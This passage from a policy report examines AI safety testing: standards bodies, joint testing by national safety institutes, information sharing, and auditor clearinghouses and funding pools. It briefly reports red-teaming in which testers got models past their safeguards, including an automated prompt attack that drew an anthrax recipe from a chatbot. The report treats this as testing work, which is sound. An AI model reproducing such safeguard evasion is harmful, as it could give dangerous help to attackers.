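It is too early to judge whether the British guidance has changed what developers do. Its effects will also be harder for outsiders to check than those of guidance on published tests, because most of the relevant work happens inside the companies. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to see whether those companies follow such advice.

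### How a standards body adopts a text

The best-known standards bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42. According to Fort, the committee had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in August 2024, and had published 31 standards with another 35 in development.

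A standard begins as a proposal from a member. If enough countries support it, experts in a working group write a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote. At the main vote, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote have to approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If all 39 participating countries voted and nobody else did, ten votes against the draft would block it.

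The whole process usually takes about three years, which is slow for AI. If time horizons for hacking kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, they would grow about 200-fold in three years. A test that was difficult when the committee started work could be trivial by the time the standard came out.

ISO and IEC usually review a standard every five years, although a committee can start a revision earlier. Guidelines can change much faster. The American institute released the first draft of its guidelines on managing the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and the second in January 2025 (NIST, *Guidelines*, 2024).

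ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, which makes them harder for small testing groups to use. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so they may be able to keep out requirements that would be expensive for them. Fort thinks safety institutes could counter this influence by giving national delegations independent technical advice.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards, but a disproportionate number of its participants are American. Critics of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, complain that its procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. These standards have more legal weight than most voluntary ones because companies that follow them will find it easier to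 show that they have complied with the Act.

NIST is trying to speed up the early stages by writing "zero drafts". It collects comments on a subject, prepares as complete a draft as it can and plans to submit it to a standards body. The project began in March 2025 with two subjects, documentation and testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first draft, on documentation, appeared in July 2026. NIST has released a detailed outline for testing. A good draft could save a committee a lot of writing, but the first one took 16 months, and the countries on the committee will still have to agree.

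### Three ways for institutes to take part

Fort compares three groups that could develop standards for frontier AI safety, judging each by how quickly it could respond to change, how widely people would accept its decisions and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul Declaration's original signatories | High | Low | High | Shared tests and safety thresholds |
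| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures that build trust, such as incident response plans |
| The existing ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Common terms and ways for systems to work together |

The Seoul group consists of the European Union and ten countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan. Its members have similar political systems and already know one another, so they could agree on a test quickly and revise it often. Other countries might reject the test as a rich countries' standard. Most of the institutes would also need a broader mandate and more staff. Fort suggests that the group could submit its finished work to ISO and IEC. This would combine the speed of a small group with the acceptance of a large one, at least if the larger committee did not rewrite everything.

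A group with China would include the two countries with the strongest AI industries, and Fort expects that other countries would adopt much of what the two agreed on. But the political obstacles are considerable. American officials suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China might not want to join a group made up mostly of American allies. CAISSI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes work to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the institute was looking for a neutral text.

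The existing committee is the easiest to use, since it already has members, rules and a list of projects. But each country sends only one standards organisation to ISO, so a safety institute would normally have to advise its national delegation or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. The committee got a low mark for expertise because its members know less about advanced AI than the institutes do, so Fort thinks the institutes' advice would help.

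Fort recommends using all three for different kinds of standards. This seems sensible for separate subjects such as vocabulary and incident response. It could cause trouble where subjects overlap, since a testing standard from the Seoul group might define "safeguard" differently from an ISO vocabulary. Having the same institutes advise every group would reduce this risk, but the smaller institutes may not have enough staff to attend all the meetings.

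### Standardising too early or too late

Without common rules, test results can be hard to compare. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If one institute published the lower figure and another the higher one, readers might think the results came from two very different models. A government could then restrict the wrong model, or a company could choose whichever institute gave the more favorable result.

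A standard that fixed the token budget could do more harm than no standard. Suppose a committee had decided in 2024 that 10 million tokens were enough for any cyber test. Testers who followed the standard would have missed every model's ability to complete The Last Ones. A developer could also have used the standard as an excuse not to test further. This would be worse if a law referred to the standard, because a legislature might have to act before testers could officially use a better method.

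The two worries apply to different parts of a test. As models improve, a fixed token budget or passing score can become wrong, but a requirement that testers state their token budget, model version and safeguards does not. It therefore makes sense to standardise reporting first and leave budgets and thresholds in guidelines that public bodies can revise within months.

Reporting test conditions would still leave many results incomparable. If two institutions used different budgets, readers would not know what either would have found with the other's. To address this, testers could run each model under a common condition that requires few resources, as well as under their own best conditions. The common condition would allow comparisons, while the best conditions would give a better idea of the danger. Testers would have to replace the common condition regularly as models reached the maximum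 score, and warn readers not to treat the lower score it produces as the limit of a model's ability.

NIST has not been entirely consistent about whether testing practices are ready to standardise. In a 2024 plan, which Fort summarises, it listed shared testing practices among the urgent subjects that were ready. In its notice for the 2026 benchmark draft, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The later assessment seems to fit the evidence better, since results still depend so much on budgets and prompts.

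The 2024 plan also listed how people and AI systems work together as a subject that needed more basic research. Uplift studies depend on this interaction, so for now a voluntary guide that NIST can revise after a few more trials suits them better than a formal standard.

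## Joint testing and international bodies

Two competent institutes can give the same model the same tasks and still get very different scores. Several governments have therefore had their institutes test models together, mainly to learn how much the testers' choices affect the results.

### Why two institutes get different scores

Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo each test whether an AI agent leaks customers' bank details when it answers emails. The London team writes its instructions in English and the Tokyo team writes them in Japanese, which the model's safety training may have covered less well. The Tokyo team also has to decide whether to translate the names of the agent's tools, such as a customer database. If the translated names confuse the agent, it may leak nothing because it never opens the database.

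A small computing budget makes an agent look less capable in a hacking test, but it can make the agent look safer in a test for leaks, because the agent stops before sending the email that would leak the information.

Two institutes can report different scores for identical agent behaviour if they grade it differently. Suppose human reviewers at one institute judge 40 of 100 runs safe. The other institute uses an automatic grader, which passes 18 runs that the humans failed and fails 5 that they passed. The first institute would report that 40 per cent of runs were safe, and the second would report 53 per cent.

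Institutes that want to compare two models should use the same tasks, language, tools, budget, number of attempts and grading for both. To find out how much one of these choices matters, they should change only that choice and use the same model throughout. They also have to agree on the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards are on.

### From two institutes to ten members

The British and American institutes began by jointly testing single models. In November 2024 they examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, hacking and software abilities. They got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* They published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 the next month. They were still working together in the summer of 2026, when they assessed Kimi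 K3.

The International Network is larger, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Kenya is a member, although it had only announced plans for an institute when the Network first met. India has an institute but is not a member. Germany and Italy joined the agreement behind the Network, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, but neither is a member now.

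In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The omission probably made membership easier for the Trump administration to accept, although the British government did not give that as a reason.

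The change of focus is practical because governments that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on measurement methods. They may, however, produce careful measurements without agreeing on what to use them for.

### The pilot and the language exercise

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. For the pilot, in November 2024, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to discuss how to make such software work together. They also documented and compared their methods. Members concluded from these early exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

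The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Language matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Kiswahili.

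The United States is not on that list or on the list of participants in the exercise that followed. It is still a member of the Network, and its institute has kept working with Britain's, but most of the joint work on methods in 2025 seems to have gone ahead without it.

### The exercise on agents

The Network published the results of its third and largest exercise, on AI agents, at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the two strands of the exercise.

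| | Leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | Britain |
| Models tested | One open-weight, one closed | Two open-weight |
| Tasks | About 1,500, with about 1,200 tools | Cybench and Intercode, two public benchmarks |
| Languages | Nine, including Farsi, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Not a subject of the test |
| Main question | Do agents behave safely, and can other models grade them? | Which test settings change the result? |

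In the strand on leaks and fraud, the agents passed about 40 per cent of the safety tests in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent. This suggests that models are less safe when carrying out tasks as agents than in conversation, but the evidence is weak because the models, topics and amount of data also changed. On average, the agents were slightly safer in English than in the other languages, though not for every model or type of risk.

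Members also used two language models as graders and compared their judgements with those of human reviewers. The graders disagreed with the reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages they were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An institute that relied on them alone would therefore tend to overstate how safe agents are.

The need for language skills is perhaps the best practical argument for joint testing. Checking the automatic graders required people who could read nine languages, and few institutes have them on staff. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea each translated the tasks into their own languages and reviewed the results. France and Kenya also wrote new tasks and tools.

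The reviewers found that a pass or fail grade was too crude. An agent may leak nothing because it recognised the danger, or because it could not use the database. Improving the agent's skill might make it dangerous in the second case, but not in the first. The participants recommended grading the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome, and recording the logic of its reasoning separately from its safety.

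In the hacking strand, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started with the same settings. They gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and set the temperature to 0.7, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each team then changed different settings.

One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Identical settings can therefore be unfair, since running both models at a high temperature would have made the sensitive one look worse than it was. The participants recommended first trying a few settings on a handful of tasks and choosing the best for each model. A fair comparison may require institutes to standardize how settings are chosen, and how much effort goes into choosing them, instead of the settings themselves.

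Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, because one model gave up quickly and the other used its extra tokens unproductively. But in UK AISI's tests a year later, newer models needed higher limits on some hacking tasks, which supports the Network's general advice to raise the limit until more tokens stop helping.

The agents also ran into software faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. The strand covered only two models and a few variations, so it can't show how much each setting matters in general.

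The Network withheld the names of all the models in the exercise. This kept attention on the methods, but it also meant that customers could not use the results to choose a model and developers faced no public pressure to fix the weaknesses.

### What the members agreed

Members have since worked on written guidance. In February 2026, AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points of agreement:

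1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Report methods and reasons clearly enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the effort to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. Describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
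6. Make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
7. Estimate the uncertainty, and design tests that resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

Two institutes could follow all eight and still publish different scores, since one might measure a model's best performance and the other its performance in ordinary use. But a reader of both reports could find out why the scores differ, which is often sufficient.

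The eight points don't specify which results are too dangerous. Governments and companies had agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, and the Centre for Future Generations expected the Paris summit of February 2025 to confirm them. Methods were easier to agree on than thresholds, because a threshold would put pressure on governments to act when a model crossed it.

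Members left five questions open. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which is meant mainly for independent evaluators and complements NIST's draft on benchmarks. The document covers the choice of benchmarks, comparability, elicitation and the tracking of results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by three members on the open questions. A dash in the table means that publication mentions no separate paper.

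| Open question | Member's answer |
|---|---|
| Should every evaluation start from an account of how an ability could cause harm? | – |
| What should testers do first when resources are limited? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should testers share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards |
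| How flexible should report templates be? | – |
| How should testers evaluate a whole system, not just its model? | Singapore: build realistic settings and combine automatic with human grading |

France's advice saves money, but like UK AISI's 2024 testing plan, it depends on the light tests not missing an ability. The question about harm is probably the hardest to settle. UK AISI begins with an account of how an attack would happen, whereas a public benchmark can measure an ability without one. Institutes that start from an attack will tend to test different things from those that start from a benchmark, even if they all report their tests well.

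### What institutes should tell one another

At their first meeting, members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate", which leaves almost everything to each member's judgement. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a more definite rule for the British and American institutes, which had the best access to frontier developers.

She argues that sharing is in their own interest. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness builds trust, and well-informed partners can take on some of the work. But companies may stop cooperating if their secrets spread, and leaked information could help a rival state or a criminal.

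Thurnherr therefore argues that an institute should share useful information with the Network if it is not commercially sensitive and a leak could not help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. Otherwise, the institute should keep the information from the Network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. In uncertain cases, the decision depends on the country's priorities.

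Testing software such as Inspect is easy to share because it contains no company secrets and UK AISI has already made it public. But Thurnherr warns that too much sharing can lead to a research "monoculture" in which everyone makes the same mistakes, so running some tests on a different platform, as the Network did in its pilot, is a sensible precaution.

Thurnherr would withhold test results on a model that is not yet public. If UK AISI learned three weeks before a launch that a model could take over a company's network, telling the other nine members might leak the news to the developer's competitors, and the developer might refuse to provide its next model. This is a strong reason for secrecy, but hospitals and banks in the other nine jurisdictions may face attackers using the same model after the launch. Thurnherr's three main benefits of sharing are consensus, trust and capacity. Time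 to prepare defences seems too important to leave out. A warning to update vulnerable systems, without the model's name or the test details, might be a reasonable compromise.

Britain and Canada have since chosen something like her exception for trusted allies. Their renewed partnership of October 2026 provides for sharing sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It also covers regular exchanges about frontier AI abilities, and the two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

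Detailed test methods belong to the case-by-case group. A New York Times report in The Indian Express describes how UK AISI's staff used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. Another institute would need the algorithm to repeat the test, but a terrorist could use it too. Deciding what to share would be easier if UK AISI judged the parts of the method separately. It could tell every member what kind of attack worked and how long it took, and give the working code only to institutes that test safeguards, preferably after the developer has fixed the fault. Thurnherr also recommends dividing her categories more finely.

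She also warned that the two institutes might lose their advantage in access. Britain partly lost its advantage in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models until American agencies had tested them. An institute in that position needs rules for what it can request from others as well as what it shares.

### Who tests, who reviews and who negotiates

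Three other international efforts have similar-sounding aims, but none of them tests frontier models.

| Body | Tests models | Reviews evidence | Negotiates between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Yes, through its members | Mostly on testing methods | Only on testing practice |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes | No |
| OECD | No | Yes | Yes, on principles and policy |

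The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It is written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and UK AISI supports its production. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created its own panel of 40 scientists in 2025 to write regular assessments. Governments discuss policy in a separate UN dialogue. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, collects evidence on AI policy and gives governments a place to negotiate. It adopted AI principles in 2019.

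This division of labour is reasonable, because a panel that had to negotiate every sentence with governments would be slow to report bad news. The UN panel can give more countries a say in how to interpret test results, but it and other reviewers can use only the results that testers publish. When the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments, it also reduced the evidence available to reviewers abroad.

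### Countries without frontier developers

Most of the Network's members have no leading AI developer. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, even Britain is "not home to any major AI developers", since Google DeepMind in London belongs to an American company. These countries depend on foreign companies for early versions of closed models, which is one reason joint exercises often use open-weight models.

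Good testing can partly make up for this. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. But few countries can copy this approach, because it takes a budget like Britain's.

For a country like Kenya, the joint exercises are a more realistic way to gain influence. Kenya wrote tasks, checked results in Kiswahili and analysed transcripts of hacking attempts. It is better placed than a British or American team to notice whether an agent's behaviour makes sense in Nairobi. But it cannot make a developer correct a fault, and it cannot easily embarrass one while the Network withholds the models' names. Andy Burnham's offer to open UK AISI's expertise to other countries could help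 with skills, but would leave them dependent on Britain as well as on the companies.

China has leading developers but is not a member of the Network. Members can test Chinese models such as Kimi K3 once anyone can download them, but they are less likely to see China's closed models before release. They also cannot easily compare their methods with those of Chinese testers.

China is active in formal standards bodies. Its market regulator claims that China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Of these, 49 cover specific sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security. These figures are a poor measure of China's ability to test frontier models for severe risks.

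Thurnherr's two questions suggest where technical cooperation with China could begin. Definitions of an AI incident and templates for test reports contain few secrets, so members would lose little by discussing them with Chinese institutions. Members would have to wait, perhaps indefinitely, to discuss methods for getting hacking help from a model.

### Buckingham Palace and the G20

On 4 December 2026 King Charles hosted AI companies and the prime minister at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles. The ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for people to stay in control of it, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Under the principles, developers and deployers should also share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles do not prescribe a system of regulation,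 and press accounts describe no testing programme, though John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers had to test, verify and monitor systems as they evolve, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

Britain has more specific plans for its G20 presidency. Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, one of its four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. UK AISI's proposed standards are due before the Miami summit in December 2026. *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has also called for more international cooperation to test new models.

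The guardrail does not specify who chooses the experts, whether they get access to models without safeguards, or whether they can publish unwelcome results. A company could therefore give a friendly auditor a week of access and claim to have complied.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The American government may be the greater obstacle. According to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Politico's sources, cited in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, expect Burnham to avoid any substantial step in Miami and begin private talks instead.

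Britain might avoid part of the American objection by giving the work to the existing Network. The United States already belongs to it, and the Network's agreed points on method create no new authority. But China would then be asked to accept tests designed by a group it cannot join, so Britain would need to either admit Chinese testers to some of the work or let another body, such as the UN panel, review the results.

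## Clearinghouses for tests, testers and vulnerabilities

A clearinghouse saves many parties from dealing with one another separately. In AI testing, the word covers three jobs: collecting and comparing tests and their results, accrediting auditors and assigning them to developers, and collecting security flaws so that someone fixes them. An auditor here is an outside evaluator who checks a developer's models or safety claims.

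| | Tests and results | Auditors | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies them | Test writers, institutes, developers | Auditing firms and non-profit evaluators | Security researchers, companies, AI developers |
| Who receives them | Testers, customers, officials | Developers that need an audit | Software makers and the organisations that use their products |
| What the intermediary checks | Whether the questions are sound and the results comparable | Competence, security, conflicts of interest | Whether a flaw is real, new and serious |
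| What it has to keep secret | Test questions and dangerous details | Developers' confidential information | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

A clearinghouse has to keep test questions secret for as long as anyone uses the test, but it should publish a security flaw soon after the software maker has fixed it, because users need a reason to install the update. One body could handle tests, testers and vulnerabilities, but it would need separate rules for each.

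### Sharing tests and findings

NIST's AITE programme, which runs developers' models on withheld data and publishes the scores, is probably the closest thing to a working clearinghouse for tests. CAISSI has helped Scale AI build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have good or bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally got about 50 per cent of the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. In most cases, models that recognised a possible harmful use answered anyway.

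Scale withholds the questions, so readers have to trust that the questions are sound and the scores are accurate, even though Scale does business with AI developers. A clearinghouse could ask an independent chemist to check the questions. It could also record which models had their safeguards on and show the results alongside those of other chemistry tests. It would add little if it only copied Scale's scores into a longer list.

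An intermediary could also help decide who tests what. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators for this purpose. It listed six outside evaluators known in September 2023. Three worked on deception, while only RAND's entry mentioned biological risks. A consortium could have asked the next evaluator to work on biological risks.

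A consortium would also simplify communication. If six developers, eight evaluators and five regulators each have to deal with everyone in the other two groups, they need 118 relationships (6 × 8 + 6 × 5 + 8 × 5). With a consortium in the middle, they need 19. The drawback is that the companies being tested would be members. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted evaluators' limited independence among the problems to solve, and a consortium in which developers help choose the evaluators could reduce that independence further.

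Nobody seems to have set up the consortium in this form. The International Network coordinates some testing between governments, but companies do not belong to it.

Companies have their own exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If OpenAI's staff discover a jailbreak that also works on Claude, they can warn Anthropic before criminals find it. Such warnings are valuable, and the companies can share them faster than any public body could. But outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works because they can't see what members share or withhold, and a hospital that uses an affected model may never hear of the warning.

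Competition law limits what such an exchange can cover. Companies have a good safety reason to tell each other about a jailbreak, but a much weaker one to discuss prices or launch dates. An agreement between rivals to delay their models could look like collusion, even if they made it for safety reasons. An independent operator can reduce this risk by passing on only the technical finding.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

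Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to match auditors to developers. It would accredit auditors, help to fund them and assign them to audits, and the government would oversee the auditing firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors the developers select. "Entirely" is too strong, since UK AISI and CAISSI also test models, but the description fits most private audits.

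Accreditation is meant to help customers tell good auditors from bad ones, which they can't easily do now. A firm that only reads a developer's paperwork and a team that spends three weeks attacking the developer's systems can both offer an "AI audit". Under the plan, auditors would have to meet minimum benchmarks and standards. The clearinghouse might test applicants by giving them a model with several planted faults and counting how many they find. It would also have to check that applicants can protect an unreleased model from theft.

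Under the plan, developers that opt in would pay fees that support accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market. The fees address auditors' dependence on clients and charity. Many of the best-known evaluators are small non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was "as always" money and asked who would pay for the work. With the fees, a new firm could hire staff before winning the trust of a large developer.

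The weakest part of the plan is that membership is voluntary. Careful developers might join because they expect to pass the audits, but those that have cut corners have good reason to stay away, so the audits would mostly cover the models that need them least. A clearinghouse can counter this only if membership offers something companies want, such as access to government contracts or lower insurance premiums. Requiring developers to join would solve the problem more directly, but would take a law.

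Having a neutral clearinghouse assign auditors is meant to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose a developer needs an audit of its model's biological abilities, and four accredited firms have the right skills, but one of them also sells the developer consulting services. The clearinghouse could exclude that firm and choose among the other three at random. A lottery among all accredited firms would be harder to rig, but it might assign cybersecurity specialists to a biology audit.

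Government oversight is meant to guard against the private auditors, or the system around them, becoming lax. Garcia and Siegel Singh point to American public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board with government oversight. Before their plan, *Financial Assurance*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Department of Commerce agency, had listed similar boards for AI among suggestions from public comments.

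Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which will erode the agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. They therefore want Congress to have agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing all the work themselves. But a president who can pressure an agency that tests models can probably also pressure one that accredits the testers. The White House asked a director of CAISI to resign within days of his appointment, and it could try to have an unwelcome auditor's accreditation revoked just as quickly.

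Still, private auditors would make interference harder. An official who wants to change a finding at CAISSI has to persuade one small office. Under the plan, he would have to deal with several outside organisations that can complain in public. Published criteria, public lotteries and a right of appeal for rejected auditors would also help.

### How the auditor's incentives change

Suppose an auditor finds, a week before launch, that a model will help users break into hospital networks. The developer chose the auditor and pays it, and future work for the developer would bring the auditor $2 million in profit. The auditor has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the client if it leaves the fault out of its report, but only a 50 per cent chance if it includes it. Reporting the fault therefore costs the auditor an expected $800,000 (40 per cent of $2 million).

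Leaving the fault out is also risky. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone discovers the omission, and discovery would cost the auditor $5 million in lost business. The expected cost is $250,000. On these invented figures, the auditor is $550,000 better off staying silent.

If a pool pays auditors a fixed fee and assigns audits at random, an auditor's findings don't affect its chance of future work.

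| | Developer picks and pays | Pool assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of reporting the fault | $800,000 | $0 |
| Expected cost of leaving it out | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| More profitable choice | Leave it out | Report it |

Few auditors would make this calculation so deliberately. An auditor who wants to keep a client is more likely to call a serious fault "moderate" or to stop looking for faults too early. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards management, and that this can happen without outright fraud.

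Koivula and Tlaie propose a pool much like the one in the example. Leading companies would pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money, but that an independent non-profit should run the fund, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. That precaution is sensible, because rival developers that set auditors' fees together, or agreed not to hire a strict auditor, could be abusing their joint power as buyers.

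Even with a pool, a developer could offer its auditor a consulting contract worth more than the audit. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor's employees may also own shares in a developer or hope for a job there. The pool therefore needs rules about outside income, shareholdings and later employment. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period.

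The pool can also encourage carelessness. An auditor who gets the same fee and the same chance of future work however careful the audit is may do a careless one to save time. Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of the audits. In the example, honesty would be more profitable even without a pool if the chance of discovery were above 16 per cent ($800,000 ÷ $5 million). The rechecks should count false alarms as well as missed faults, or auditors will protect themselves by calling everything dangerous.

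### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on such a pool comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many plants there had to get a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator.

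The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

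Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

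The experiment strongly supports the package as a whole. It is weaker evidence for random assignment and central payment on their own, because the auditors under the new system also knew that someone might check their readings. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors randomly but left out the repeat visits might get a much smaller improvement.

A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, so a large gap between the two readings is hard to explain innocently. In AI testing, two competent testers can disagree in good faith because one used better prompts or a larger token budget. An AI recheck therefore has to begin with the first auditor's transcripts and settings, and it will catch obvious omissions more reliably than a lack of effort.

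Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. If only three auditors are qualified to examine biological risks, a developer can guess which one it will get and be friendly to all three. Audits in Gujarat were also mandatory, while a developer could avoid them under an opt-in scheme by declining to join.

The drop in pollution probably depended on the regulator's power to punish the worst offenders severely. An honest AI audit gives a developer less reason to change if nobody can act on it. The Gujarat result therefore applies quite well to what AI auditors report, but less well to what developers do next.

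### Licences without assignment

Some American proposals take only the first step of the Federation's plan. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system of independent verification organisations. The government sets safety standards for outcomes, and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in, and in return they get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. The model also appeared in drafts of two federal bills, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

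California put part of this into law in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register where customers will be able to look up evaluators.

These laws create a partial clearinghouse, because the evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who supports the legislation, pointed out this possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). With the figures in the worked example, a register would help only if the threat of removal made discovery much more damaging for the auditor.

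Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 crash, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification did not stop the agencies from competing to be lenient.

Scholl concludes that a market of AI auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety, but his example supports only the narrower conclusion that such a market is dangerous when the seller of the risky product chooses the auditor. If the government had assigned a rating agency to each package of loans, a bank would have gained nothing by threatening to switch agencies. The agencies might still have given wrong ratings, since they could all have used the same faulty model of house prices, but they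 would have had less reason to do so on purpose.

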